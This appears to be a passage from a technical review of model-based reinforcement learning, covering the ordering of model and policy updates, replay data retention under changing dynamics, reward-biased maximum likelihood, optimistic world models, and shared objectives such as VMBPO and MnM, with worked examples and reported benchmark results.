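PAL starts training sooner and usually refits its model four times as often for the same amount of real data. But it makes fewer policy updates, at 0.8 per episode (4 every 5 episodes) against 1.25 for MAL. Rajeswaran and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately with a coarse search on DClaw-Turn. Separate tuning is reasonable for comparing two complete algorithms, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the order of play.

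Rajeswaran and colleagues also checked the models' accuracy on DClaw-Turn after 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000 real steps. PAL's model predicted the tap's angle better early in training, but MAL's was better by the end, probably because MAL had kept more varied data. Long-range errors were around 0.1 radians, or 6 degrees. Errors were smaller when the policy reacted to the model's own predicted states than when the model replayed the actions recorded in the environment. They take this to mean that the policy favours states where the model is accurate. But a competent policy would turn the tap to the goal in both the model and the environment, so the predicted and real angles could end up close even if the model was wrong about the movements in between.

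The reported results do not include the gap between imagined and real return for each order, so they do not show whether PAL tends towards optimism and MAL towards caution in practice, as exact leaders did in the small examples.

### Changing the arm and moving the goals

Two further experiments changed the reaching task partway through training. In the first, the length of the robot's forearm changed after 10,000 real steps, and PAL recovered faster. In the second, the goals moved to a different region after 8,000 steps, and MAL recovered faster. Rajeswaran and colleagues conclude that PAL suits environments whose dynamics drift and MAL suits changing tasks.

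The data each algorithm keeps can explain much of this. With the standard settings, PAL has no records of the old forearm left 2,500 steps after the change. At that point MAL has 12,500 records, and 80 per cent of them are of the old forearm. Those old records remain the majority until step 20,000.

When the goals move, the old records are still correct because the arm obeys the same physics and the reward still depends on the distance between the fingertip and a goal that the agent can observe. MAL can use all 8,000 of its records, while PAL has already discarded the 5,000 that came from the untrained policy. Those 5,000 may cover movements that the trained policy no longer makes.

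MAL also makes 25 policy updates per round, which would help it adapt to new goals even if its model were no better than PAL's. Rajeswaran and colleagues mention both explanations, but their experiment cannot separate them. Doing so would require testing PAL with all its data and MAL with only recent data. Neither combination is quite natural, because PAL's follower is supposed to fit the current policy's data, and MAL pools old data to keep its model from changing too fast. But PAL could give old data a low weight, and MAL could take small steps on new data alone.

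### Changing only the memory

Later experiments kept the learning algorithm fixed and varied the data. *Live in the Moment* (Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2022) did this in environments that never change. It modified MBPO, which trains its policy partly on simulated steps and normally fits its model to all past data equally. The modified version gives more weight to data from past policies that resemble the current one. Over eight seeds, the return rose from 3,126 to 3,641 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and from 4,148 to 5,885 on Humanoid. Giving more weight to recent data, whichever policy it came from, helped less, reaching at best 3,383 on Hopper and 5,198 on Humanoid. Fitting the model mainly to data relevant to the current policy can therefore speed up learning without changing the order of play, and this may account for some of PAL's lead in 2020.

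Discarding old data altogether is riskier. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Thompson and Konidaris, 2026) compares keeping all the data with keeping only the latest 10,000 transitions when training DreamerV3 on a simulated two-legged walker. The table gives the average return over five seeds, measured after the change in dynamics in runs that had one.

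| Change to the walker | All data | Latest 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Motors drop to half strength for good** | 177 | 323 |
| **Motors alternate between full and half strength** | 481 | 290 |
| **No change** | 936 | 735 |

Forgetting helped only when the old dynamics never returned. The last row seems to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, but they gave old data less weight rather than deleting it. The gain in the first row also depended on the data being recent. In separate runs with the same change, the latest 10,000 transitions gave a return of 288, compared with 220 for all data and 128 for a random sample of 10,000 from the whole history. With another algorithm, TD-MPC2, forgetting made almost no difference after permanent damage to a motor, but it still hurt performance when the old dynamics kept returning.

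Yang and colleagues use a simple calculation to show why the size of the change matters. Suppose the agent estimates one number by averaging N noisy records. A fraction ρ of them are out of date and wrong by M, and each record's noise has standard deviation σ. The expected squared error is

- ρ²M² + σ²/N if the agent keeps everything, and
- σ²/w if it keeps only the w fresh records.

Forgetting is therefore better when

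M > (σ/ρ) √(1/w − 1/N).

For the reaching arm, 2,500 steps after the forearm changed, w = 2,500, N = 12,500 and ρ = 0.8. This gives a threshold of only 0.022σ, so even a very small change would justify dropping the old data if the model had to estimate just one number. A neural network has to estimate far more from the same records, so losing data harms its accuracy much more. On the walker, dropping the old data still hurt performance when the motors permanently lost 40 per cent of their strength, but helped when they lost 50 per cent.

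An agent could also keep its old data until it detects a change. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) modified DreamerV3 to discard all but the latest 10,000 transitions when its prediction error suddenly rises. When gravity doubled, the agent detected the change within 200 to 1,000 frames. To compare responses fairly, Yang also triggered each one at the known moment of the change. Discarding the old data gave an average return of 323 over the next 30,000 frames and 459 over the following 60,000, while keeping everything gave 268 and 256. Resetting the part of the network that predicts the dynamics gave 171 and 441. It eventually caught up, but it first had to relearn what the old network already knew. When gravity rose by only half, keeping everything was better, with a return of about 900 against 716. These results come from three seeds that shared one pretrained agent, so they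 may not hold as well for agents trained from scratch.

Gradual change raises the same problem. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) optimises the policy in the current model, as MAL does, and adds a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. The method was tested on a real radio-controlled car that had to turn and park. At first the best manoeuvre was to drift into place, but from the 14th episode the maximum throttle began to fall. After 30 episodes, an agent that regularly deleted its stored data could still park, while one that had kept everything could not. An agent with the policy as follower can therefore cope with changing dynamics if it discards old data. This suggests that PAL's faster recovery in 2020 came at least partly from discarding old data.

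Iten and colleagues also show that old data can make a model overconfident. Their theory uses Gaussian processes, which are models that estimate their own uncertainty. The estimated uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, even if the data describe dynamics that no longer exist. A designer who relies on this estimate to identify unreliable predictions would then get no warning.

### When the new reward has to be learned

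In the 2020 experiment with moved goals, the rule for calculating the reward stayed the same. If the rule changes and the agent has to learn the new one from data, a long memory can be a disadvantage.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, used a test with two end points. The first gives a reward of 4 and the second a reward of 2, so the agent learns to go to the first. The first reward then drops to 1. For the rest of training, the agent starts near the first end point and cannot leave the area, so it sees the new reward but gets no new data about the route to the second. The test is whether the agent now heads for the second end point when it starts elsewhere.

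DreamerV2 and an earlier agent, PlaNet, failed this test. If the agent keeps a lot of data, the old rewards distort the model. For example, a model that averages old and new records of the first end point will predict a reward above 2 until new records outnumber old ones by two to one. If the agent keeps little data, it loses the records of the rest of the environment, including the route it now needs. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues deleted old records only from the neighbourhood of each new one, which substantially improved both agents' ability to adapt.

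MAL's advantage with new goals therefore depends on what has changed. A learned dynamics model can transfer well when the reward is modeled separately. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) moved a real robot to a new task and found that transferring only the encoder and dynamics model worked about as well as transferring everything. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, build this separation into the model by predicting reward only from a small set of symbols that describe the state. The model can then adapt to a new reward defined on those symbols without more data from the environment.

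An agent can miss some changes no matter which data it keeps. In the maze experiments reported in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024), a Dreamer agent adapted fully when harmless lava became harmful, but it never found the shortcut that opened when harmful lava became safe. As in the safe-or-risky game, an agent that wrongly expects harm stays away, so it gets no new data. Deleting its old data would not by itself provide any. An agent with a rule-based model did find the shortcut, so the problem can be avoided.

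### Later uses of order and sample efficiency today

Some later work has varied the leader in games between other pairs of learners. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (2022) tried each player as leader in a game between a policy and a learned reward function. Both versions gave more consistent results than methods with simultaneous gradient steps, although those methods also used a different loss. Martinez and colleagues compared the two orders more directly by swapping the leader and follower in SCORER, and performance fell. However, neither player in SCORER is a model of the environment.

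MAL's main practical drawback is the computation needed to optimise a policy fully in every new model. According to *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (2023), the number of simulated steps needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and the resulting policy may exploit the model's errors.

Rajeswaran and colleagues reported in 2020 that PAL needed about half as many real steps as MBPO, then the leading model-based method, on three standard OpenAI Gym tasks. They also reported that PAL and MAL had about a tenfold advantage over the other methods, whose results they took from an earlier paper and did not rerun. PAL's lead did not last long, as a reweighted version of MBPO from Wang and colleagues reached a return of 3,000 on Hopper in 30,000 steps, where other model-based methods needed almost 60,000. This roughly twofold gain came from changing only how the model learns.

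By 2026, much of the research had moved on to DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, and to how quickly a trained agent adapts. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that an agent based on DreamerV3 took about 40,000 steps to adapt from a simulated car to a real one, and about 10,000 to adapt to a single change in the real car's dynamics. Palafox and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the new data needed to a few seconds' worth. Their method uses a second network to make small adjustments to the model, and requires pretraining on many variants of the environment. The 2026 experiments on discarding old data did not include PAL or MAL, so they do not show how either compares with current agents.

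## Paying the model for imagined reward

With a neutral payoff, an agent can stay in the never-risky equilibrium indefinitely, because no data contradict its low estimate of the risky action. One remedy is to pay the model for predicting high returns. The model then maximises

average log-likelihood of the data + α × imagined return,

where α is called the reward weight. The payoff is neutral when α is zero and cooperative when α is positive, because the model then shares the policy's interest in a high imagined return.

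### The gradient of imagined return

Take an imagined trajectory τ with return R(τ). Its probability is a product of the starting state's probability, the policy's action probabilities and the model's transition probabilities. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the transition terms depend on the model's parameters, so

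∇Ĵ = E[ R(τ) Σₜ ∇ log P̂(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ].

This is the ordinary policy gradient with log P̂(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) in place of log π(aₜ | sₜ). A policy update makes an action more likely if high returns tend to follow it, and this update does the same for the model's next states. The agent can estimate the gradient from imagined trajectories alone.

The estimate is noisy, but subtracting a baseline from the return reduces the noise. The baseline doesn't change the estimate's average as long as it doesn't depend on the next state, because the next-state probabilities add up to 1. *Maximize to Explore* (Liu, Lu et al., 2023) subtracts the expected return of the current state and action. A transition then becomes more likely only if it led to a higher return than that action usually does.

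### More optimism where data are thin

Suppose that the risky action has succeeded in six of ten tries, the policy always takes it, and α = 0.5. The model maximises

0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q) + 0.5q.

Setting the derivative to zero gives q² + q − 1.2 = 0, so the estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.704. If the data contain no tries of the risky action, the likelihood doesn't depend on q. The objective then reduces to 0.5q, so the estimate goes to 1.

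What matters is the action's share of the data. If the same ten tries are among 100 records, the other 90 being of the safe action, the estimate rises to 0.929. In general, for an action with m tries among t records and a share s of successes, a small rise is approximately

αt × s(1 − s)/m.

The rise is therefore largest for actions that have been tried only a few times. It is also larger when outcomes are hard to predict, because an exaggerated estimate then reduces the likelihood less.

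### Reward-biased maximum likelihood

Kumar and Becker introduced this kind of objective in 1982 to correct the pessimistic bias of closed-loop identification. Their method, reward-biased maximum likelihood estimation, favors models in which the best policy would achieve a high return. The agent then follows the fitted model's optimal policy. The original version multiplies the likelihood by a power of that best return. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Hung, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) gives the additive form, which adds the weighted return to the log-likelihood.

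The proof needs α to go to zero, but slowly enough that tα goes to infinity, as it does when α = 1/√t. Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, summarise the argument. Because α goes to zero, the likelihood dominates in the long run, so the limiting model θ∞ still predicts correctly what its optimal policy φ will earn. Because tα goes to infinity, the best return under θ∞ is at least the best real return. Together these give

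best real return ≤ best return under θ∞ = real return of φ ≤ best real return.

The two ends are the same quantity, so φ is optimal.

The approximate formula for the rise shows why both conditions matter. If the agent keeps taking an action, m grows in proportion to t and the rise disappears as α goes to zero. If the agent has stopped taking an action, m stays fixed and the pressure to raise the action's estimate grows with tα until the agent tries it again.

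For example, suppose that the risky action has succeeded in only three of ten tries, although its true chance of success is 0.8, and the agent now plays safe. For any q below 0.5, the best return in the model is 0.5, so a small increase in q does not raise it. The estimate stays at 0.3 until tα reaches 16.8, then jumps to about 0.67, where the gain in return outweighs the loss of likelihood.

| Reward weight α | Agent retries the risky action after | Optimism about frequently taken actions |
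|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 34 records | permanent |
| **1/√t** | 282 records | fades |
| **10/t** | never | fades |

A permanent weight on optimism can make the agent keep choosing a bad action. If the true chance of success is 0.45 and α stays at 0.5, the model's estimate settles at 0.572 however much data the agent collects. The policy keeps taking the risky action and earns an average of 0.45 per round, when the safe action would earn 0.5. The estimate stays too high because the gain from optimism in the model's objective outweighs the loss of fit to the data.

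Kumar and Becker's method converges in the Cesàro sense, meaning on average over time. The agent may still occasionally switch to worse policies, but only for a vanishing share of the rounds, so its average reward approaches the best possible. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues write in *Optimistic World Models* that the model also converges to the true dynamics, but the chain of inequalities shows only that the model's predictions become right for the actions φ takes. The agent may never try an action that could not beat φ even under the most favourable plausible model, so the model may stay wrong about that action.

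Mete, Singh and colleagues also prove that, for finite sets of states and actions, the total reward the agent loses compared with the best policy grows only logarithmically with time. Their tα is a constant times a logarithm of t. The constant has to be large if the best policy is only slightly better than the second best, and an agent would not normally know that gap. The constant matters a lot in practice, because with tα = ln t, the agent in the example would need almost 20 million records before it retried the risky action.

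### An exact gradient that can still get stuck

Here the model is the leader. The policy maximises the same imagined return that appears in the model's objective, and the likelihood depends only on data already recorded, so by the envelope argument the implicit term in the model's gradient is zero. The gradient is therefore the same as if the policy were fixed. Scoring the fit on recorded data also removes a leading model's incentive to steer the policy towards states that are easy to predict.

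But an exact gradient only describes the effect of small changes. When q = 0.3, the policy never takes the risky action, so the gradient of imagined return with respect to q is zero and the estimate does not move. Kumar and Becker's method finds the better estimate of 0.67 because it compares all models, including distant ones. A method that takes gradient steps needs some randomness in the policy's imagined actions. If the policy takes the risky action five per cent of the time, the reward term pushes q upwards with five per cent of its full strength.

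### Optimistic World Models

Mete, Sheikh and colleagues added this incentive to DreamerV3 and STORM. The extra loss for the model is

−α Σ Aₜ log P̂(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − η Σ H(P̂(· | sₜ, aₜ)).

Aₜ is the advantage, the amount by which the imagined return from step t exceeds the critic's estimate, scaled by the typical spread of returns. Minimising the first term makes transitions with a positive advantage more likely. H is the entropy of the predicted next state, and η is its weight. The entropy term rewards the model for spreading out its predictions, which counteracts the first term's tendency to concentrate probability on a few lucky outcomes. The rest of the training is unchanged.

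They used a constant α of 0.0001. Even a weight this small can matter for actions the agent has rarely taken. In the safe-or-risky game, after 100,000 steps, it would raise an estimate of 0.6 to 0.775 if the agent had taken the risky action ten times, but by only 0.00002 if the agent had taken it at every step. This example is only a rough guide to the effect on a neural network, where changing one prediction also affects others.

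The main test was Atari100K, a set of 26 video games with about two hours of play per game. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 per cent and a human player gets 100 per cent. DreamerV3 averaged 97.45 per cent across the games and the optimistic version averaged 152.68 per cent, with ten runs per game.

Two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 97 per cent of that gain. Across the other 24, the average rose only from 70.2 to 72.0 per cent. The median over all 26 games was about 23 per cent for both agents, and the optimistic version scored higher in 14 games, lower in 11 and the same in one. On Krull, the median run was worse with optimism (7,215 points against 8,955), so a few exceptional runs produced the higher average. The improvement on Up N Down was more consistent, and the median run rose from 14,185 to 51,325 points. For STORM, the average over the 26 games rose from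 75.90 to 80.68 per cent.

Optimism should help most when rewards are sparse, because the agent then gets little guidance from the rewards it has already found. The table gives average scores on sparse-reward tasks.

| Task | Agent | Standard | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Private Eye** | DreamerV3 | 894 | 1,676 |
| **Private Eye** | STORM | 116 | 2,120 |
| **Freeway** | DreamerV3 | 0 | 0 |
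| **Freeway** | STORM | 0 | 6.4 |
| **Acrobot Swingup Sparse** | DreamerV3 | 8.4 | 34.6 |
| **Cartpole Swingup Sparse** | DreamerV3 | 664 | 747 |

Results varied more between runs than can be seen from the averages. In both Private Eye comparisons the median run scored 100 with or without optimism, and STORM's median run on Freeway stayed at zero. Optimism seems to have helped some runs find rewards that others still missed. The gain on Acrobot was more consistent. The median rose from 1.5 to 28, which is still very low on a scale that goes up to 1,000. In longer runs of 40 million samples, the optimistic DreamerV3 scored nearly twice as high as the standard version on Private Eye. On Montezuma's Revenge, another game with very sparse rewards, it reached the same score as the standard version with fewer samples.

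Scores on most of the other robot control tasks changed little, and some results got worse. DreamerV3's score for making a one-legged robot stand fell from 466 to 432, and its score for using camera images to spin an object with a simulated finger fell from 710 to 629. STORM went from winning at Pong by 7 points on average to losing by about 1.

Mete, Sheikh and colleagues varied the settings on Cartpole Swingup Sparse. With α = 0.1 the agent performed poorly, and with η = 0.03 it did not learn at all. Removing the entropy term also lowered performance. They tested several schedules for reducing α, but the main results use a constant α, which does not meet the conditions of the 1982 proof. They suggest that adapting α to the agent's experience could work better, and leave open whether the gradient-based method converges. The extra loss increased DreamerV3's training time on one game by 20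 per cent, from 115 to 138 minutes.

### Choosing the most favourable plausible model

Another way to be optimistic is to keep a set of models that are plausible given the data and optimise the policy in the most favourable one. This set is called an uncertainty set or confidence set. With six successes in ten tries, the standard error of the success rate is 0.155. If the set extends one standard error either way, the most favourable estimate is 0.755. After 1,000 tries with the same success rate, it would be 0.615. The optimism shrinks automatically as data accumulate, but the agent needs a reliable measure of its own uncertainty.

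Searching a set of neural networks for the most favourable one is usually intractable. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, found a practical substitute, H-UCRL. They write a plausible next state as

mean prediction + β × uncertainty × η,

where β sets the size of the set and each component of η lies between −1 and 1. (This η has nothing to do with the entropy weight.) The planner treats η as an extra set of controls, so the agent plans as if it could choose its own luck, within the limits of what it doesn't know. An ordinary planning algorithm can then find the policy and the favourable model together.

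One test of H-UCRL was swinging up a pendulum, with a reward only near the top and a penalty for using the motor. Without the penalty, every method tested succeeded. With a high penalty, only H-UCRL succeeded, because the other methods estimated that doing nothing would earn the most reward. On two robot arm tasks with more informative rewards, optimism made no difference. The guarantee for H-UCRL assumes that the true dynamics stay within the model's uncertainty bounds everywhere with high probability, and its bound on lost reward grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

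The extra controls also require more computation. A simulated humanoid with 21 controls and 67 state variables would need 88 controls. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) uses a version of H-UCRL that needs less computation. It draws several plausible next states at random and keeps the one with the highest reward. This rule compares rewards only one step ahead, so it helps little when the reward comes much later.

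Liu and colleagues avoid the set by returning to a weighted sum of imagined return and log-likelihood. They fix tα in advance at a value that grows with the square root of the planned number of episodes. If the true model is among the candidates and the problem has enough structure for past data to be informative about new situations, the total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving the average loss per episode takes about four times as many episodes. For their experiments, they added only the model's reward gradient to MBPO. The modified version consistently did better than plain MBPO on simulated robots that got no reward until they reached a target speed.

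Mete, Sheikh and colleagues describe reward-biased estimation as the Lagrangian dual of the search over a confidence set, meaning that a penalty for poor fit replaces a strict limit on it. Liu and colleagues reject this description for their own method because they fix the reward weight beforehand rather than adjusting it to the data. Reward-biased estimation and the confidence-set search can behave differently. In the example with three successes in ten tries, no reward weight gives an estimate between 0.3 and 0.67, but a confidence set could give 0.55, which is enough to make the agent try the risky action again.

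A variant in *Incentivize without Bonus* (2025) scores the model by the best return any policy can get in it, minus the return it predicts for the policy that has just run. Predicting a higher return for that policy therefore doesn't raise the score. Predicting that a different policy would do better does raise it, but understating the return of the policy that has just run can too.

In *SOMBRL*, Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) leave the model's payoff neutral and put the optimism in the policy's reward. The policy plans with the mean prediction and gets a bonus for visiting states and actions where the model is uncertain. They prove that, under assumptions about the dynamics and with a large enough bonus, every policy's imagined return plus bonus is at least its real return, with high probability. Optimising this sum therefore has the same effect as choosing a favourable model,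 without searching over models. In their small-scale tests, H-UCRL needed about three times as much computing time as SOMBRL.

Adding the bonus to Dreamer made little difference on most tasks that used images. It helped on Venture, a game with sparse rewards where standard Dreamer scored nothing, and on two control tasks that penalized large actions. On a real radio-controlled car with a sparse reward for parking, the method without the bonus succeeded in only one of five attempts. In the other four, the car ended up staying still, much like an agent in the never-risky equilibrium. With the bonus, the car learned to park within 20 episodes.

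This arrangement keeps optimism out of the model's predictions, so a developer can read the forecast and the bonus separately. When the model itself is trained to increase imagined reward, the optimism is mixed into its predictions. A developer then needs real trials, or a second model trained only for accuracy, to find out how well the policy will do.

### When the environment corrects optimism

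Optimism is corrected when the policy acts on it, the environment shows the result and the reward weight α shrinks. Suppose α = 1/√t and the risky action's true chance of success is only 0.3. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent would take that action about 60 times, for a total loss of about 12. Optimism avoids a much larger loss when the risky action is good. If the true chance is 0.8, one run in four without the reward weight gets stuck playing safe, and these runs add about 750 to the average loss across all runs over 10,000 rounds.

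In offline learning, the agent can't test its estimates by acting. If the dataset has no tries of the risky action, any positive α moves the estimate to 1, and the policy chooses that action despite the lack of data. If the true chance were 0.3, the imagined return would be 0.7 higher than the real return, and no new data would correct the error. Offline methods that include imagined return in the model's objective therefore tend to use a negative α.

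Even in online learning, testing a prediction can do too much harm. Mete, Singh and colleagues assume that under every policy the agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time, so no mistake is permanent. A robot that breaks when it tests an optimistic prediction does not meet this assumption.

Optimism also can't correct a model that is too coarse. When the model uses a single success rate for both the reliable action B and the unreliable but higher-reward action C, raising that rate makes both look better, and the policy still chooses C.

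## Shared objectives for model and policy

A positive reward weight gives the model a share in the policy's payoff. Under full cooperation, the two players maximise one and the same function, F(P̂, π). (Reward-biased likelihood on a fixed dataset already fits this description, because the policy has no effect on the likelihood.)

### Why the order stops mattering

A leading model chooses the P̂ for which the policy's best reply gives the highest F. The outcome is therefore the highest value of F over all pairs of model and policy. A leading policy reaches the same value, since

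max over P̂ of [max over π of F(P̂, π)] = max over π of [max over P̂ of F(P̂, π)].

When the leader and follower share an objective, replies that are equally good for the follower are equally good for the leader, so it doesn't matter how the follower breaks ties. The implicit term in the leader's gradient also vanishes at the follower's best response, by the envelope theorem.

A simple choice of F in the safe-or-risky game is the imagined return minus the model's loss. If the policy always takes the risky action, the best q under this F is 0.89, slightly above the true value of 0.8.

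| | q = 0.3 | q = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| **Always risky** | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| **Never risky** | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An exact leader reaches the top right cell whether the model or the policy leads, but learners that take turns improving F may not. If they start with q = 0.3 and a policy that plays safe, neither can raise F alone, so they stay at the never-risky equilibrium even though they share an objective.

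A shared objective doesn't guarantee an accurate score either. The best score is 0.86, but no policy can achieve a real return above 0.8. A shared objective has to be tied to the real return to be useful.

### A bound on the real return

Two methods use the same short derivation to give the model and policy a shared objective. Chow, Ryu and colleagues (2020) introduced VMBPO in *Variational Model-based Policy Optimization*, and Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) changed VMBPO's objective to create MnM in *Mismatched No More*.

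Give every trajectory τ a positive score f(τ). Write P(τ) and P̂(τ) for the trajectory's probability in the environment and in the model, under the same policy. An average over real trajectories equals an average over imagined ones if each imagined trajectory gets the weight P(τ)/P̂(τ). The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

log E[f(τ)] ≥ Ê[ log f(τ) + Σ log( P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) / P̂(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ) ],

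where E averages over the environment and Ê over the model. The starting state and the policy's action probabilities are the same in both, so they cancel, and only the transition probabilities remain in the sum.

That sum acts as a realism penalty. It lowers the score of transitions that the model predicts more often than they occur and raises the score of those it predicts less often. Its average over the model's own predictions is minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the neutral loss, so the penalty is unlimited when the model predicts something impossible but only modest when it leaves out something that happens.

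MnM uses the return as the score, f = R, so its objective is a lower bound on the logarithm of the real return. VMBPO uses f = exp(ηR), where η is a positive constant, so log f is ηR.

### One step with two possible rewards

Suppose the only action yields a reward of 2 or 1 with equal probability, so the real return is 1.5. The model assigns probability m to the reward of 2. The table gives the imagined return, the lower bound on the real return from MnM (the exponential of its objective), and VMBPO's objective with η = 1.

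| m | Imagined return | MnM's guarantee | VMBPO's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.50 (the truth)** | 1.50 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| **0.67** | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.61 |
| **0.73** | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.62 |
| **1.00** | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.31 |

MnM's best model predicts the higher reward with probability 2/3. Without the realism penalty, the expected return under this model is 1.67, above the real return of 1.5. With the penalty, the reward of 2 scores ln 2 + ln(0.5/0.667) and the reward of 1 scores ln 1 + ln(0.5/0.333). Both equal exactly ln 1.5, the logarithm of the real return. A biased model can therefore give a valid bound, and here the bound is tighter than the one from an accurate model.

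The general rule is that the best model weights each trajectory by its return:

P̂(τ) = P(τ) R(τ) / E[R(τ)].

Wei and colleagues describe another method, DAM, which has a different aim but leads to the same weighting. DAM estimates the real return from imagined trajectories, multiplying each one's return by P(τ)/P̂(τ), and chooses the model that makes this estimate least noisy. In the example, the corrected rewards are 2 × 0.75 and 1 × 1.5. Both equal 1.5, so a single imagined step gives the right answer.

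Over many steps, the rule needs a qualification. Eysenbach and colleagues state it for MnM's objective, but their proof covers a tighter and more complicated variant. To handle discounting, they treat the return as the reward at a randomly chosen stopping time, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). The simpler objective applies Jensen's inequality to the stopping time as well, which gives each step the modified reward

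(1 − γ) log r + log(P/P̂) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ).

This second use of the inequality makes the bound loose when rewards vary a lot over time. The tighter variant avoids this by also learning the discount, but its best model may need to depend on the whole history, and Eysenbach and colleagues had no algorithm for it. Randomness in the policy also loosens the simpler bound. In the safe-or-risky game, MnM's guarantee for a policy that picks each action with probability 0.5 is √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.63, while the policy's real return is 0.65.

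### What the penalty does to the incentives

In the delivery robot example, a shared bound changes the model's incentives. Under the neutral payoff, falsely reporting that the hall was blocked let the model avoid a loss of 0.2. Suppose the realism penalty for the hall is also 0.2. An accurate report then scores ln 10 − 0.2 = 2.10, while the false one scores ln 5 = 1.61, because the robot ends up in the corridor. The false report would score higher only if the penalty exceeded ln 2, about 0.69.

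The penalty can even repair a model that is too coarse. Recall actions B (a 90 per cent chance of 1) and C (a 10 per cent chance of 3), where C looks better because the model has a single success rate for both. Failures earn nothing, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so MnM's best model never predicts failure. Its success rate is 1, which is badly wrong for C. But the scores are ln 1 + ln(0.9/1) = ln 0.9 for B and ln 3 + ln(0.1/1) = ln 0.3 for C. These are exactly the logarithms of the real returns, so the policy chooses B. (MnM's theory requires positive rewards, so strictly this is the limit as the reward for failure shrinks to zero.)

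This works only if the penalty estimator distinguishes B from C. If it pooled the two actions as the model does, both would get the same penalty and C would again look better than B.

### Why VMBPO favours gambles

VMBPO's objective is also a lower bound, but on ln E[exp(ηR)], which is at least η times the real return. When the model matches the real dynamics, the objective equals ηJ(π). Optimizing the model for this objective then raises the objective above that value. In the table, it reaches 1.62 for a real return of 1.5.

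Eysenbach and colleagues use a standard expansion to show where the excess comes from:

(1/η) ln E[exp(ηR)] ≈ mean of R + (η/2) × variance of R.

In the example the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the formula gives 1.625 for η = 1. VMBPO therefore ranks risky policies above safe ones with the same average. With η = 1 in the safe-or-risky game, it would take the risky action whenever that action's chance of success, s, was above 0.38, although playing safe is better when s is below 0.5. A smaller η reduces this effect. MnM's objective ranks the two actions correctly once the model is optimal, since ln s exceeds ln 0.5 exactly when s exceeds 0.5.

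Eysenbach and colleagues tested this difference in a problem with three states. The state on the right had a slightly higher reward than the one on the left, but wind blew the agent out of it half the time, so going left was better on average. MnM learned to go left, while VMBPO went right and got lower, more variable returns. In a separate gridworld calculation, MnM's objective stayed below the logarithm of the real return throughout, while VMBPO's overestimated it.

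### Estimating realism with a classifier

The realism penalty contains the environment's transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. MnM estimates the penalty with a classifier, C, a network that learns to distinguish real transitions from imagined ones. For each recorded state and action, it sees the next state that really followed and one that the model predicted. The ideal classifier's output is C = P/(P + P̂), so

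log( C / (1 − C) ) = log( P / P̂ ),

which is the penalty for that transition. In the one-step example, the ideal classifier rates the reward of 2 as real with probability 3/7, because the model predicts it too often, and the reward of 1 with probability 3/5.

MnM then repeats four updates:

1. **Policy.** Generate transitions with the model, add the penalty to the logarithm of each reward, and improve the policy and its critic on the result.
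2. **Model.** Start from recorded states and actions, predict next states, and adjust the model to raise the critic's value of those states plus log(C/(1 − C)).
3. **Classifier.** Train it on a fresh mix of real and imagined transitions.
4. **Data.** Occasionally run the policy in the environment and record what happens.

The second and third updates work like a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce convincing fakes and another learns to detect them. Here, the fakes must also lead to valuable states.

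The guarantee holds only for an ideal classifier. If the classifier in the one-step example always output 0.5, the penalty would be zero, the model would move to m = 1, and the objective would rise to ln 2, well above the real value. With a weak classifier, training thus again favors a model that overstates the policy's performance.

In VMBPO, the best model for a given value function V multiplies each transition's real probability by exp(V(s′)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Chow and colleagues fit this model to recorded transitions, weighting each by exp(ηr + V(s′) − Q(s, a)), where Q is the critic's value for the state and action. Transitions that turned out better than expected therefore count for more. A second network then estimates log(P̂/P), and the critic and the policy learn from the model's transitions with that estimate subtracted from the reward. In the derivation,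 the objective also penalizes the new policy for moving away from a baseline policy, which the algorithm then resets to the new policy. The full method uses eight networks.

VMBPO's gains were modest on six simulated control tasks. With the best settings for each method, it scored 2,695 on Hopper against 2,203 for MBPO, but both results varied by more than 900 between runs. The two methods scored similarly on the other five tasks, and PETS, a third method, beat both on HalfCheetah, a running robot. VMBPO's advantage was more consistent when Chow and colleagues averaged over all the settings they tried, which suggests that it needs less tuning.

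### Optimism in gridworlds

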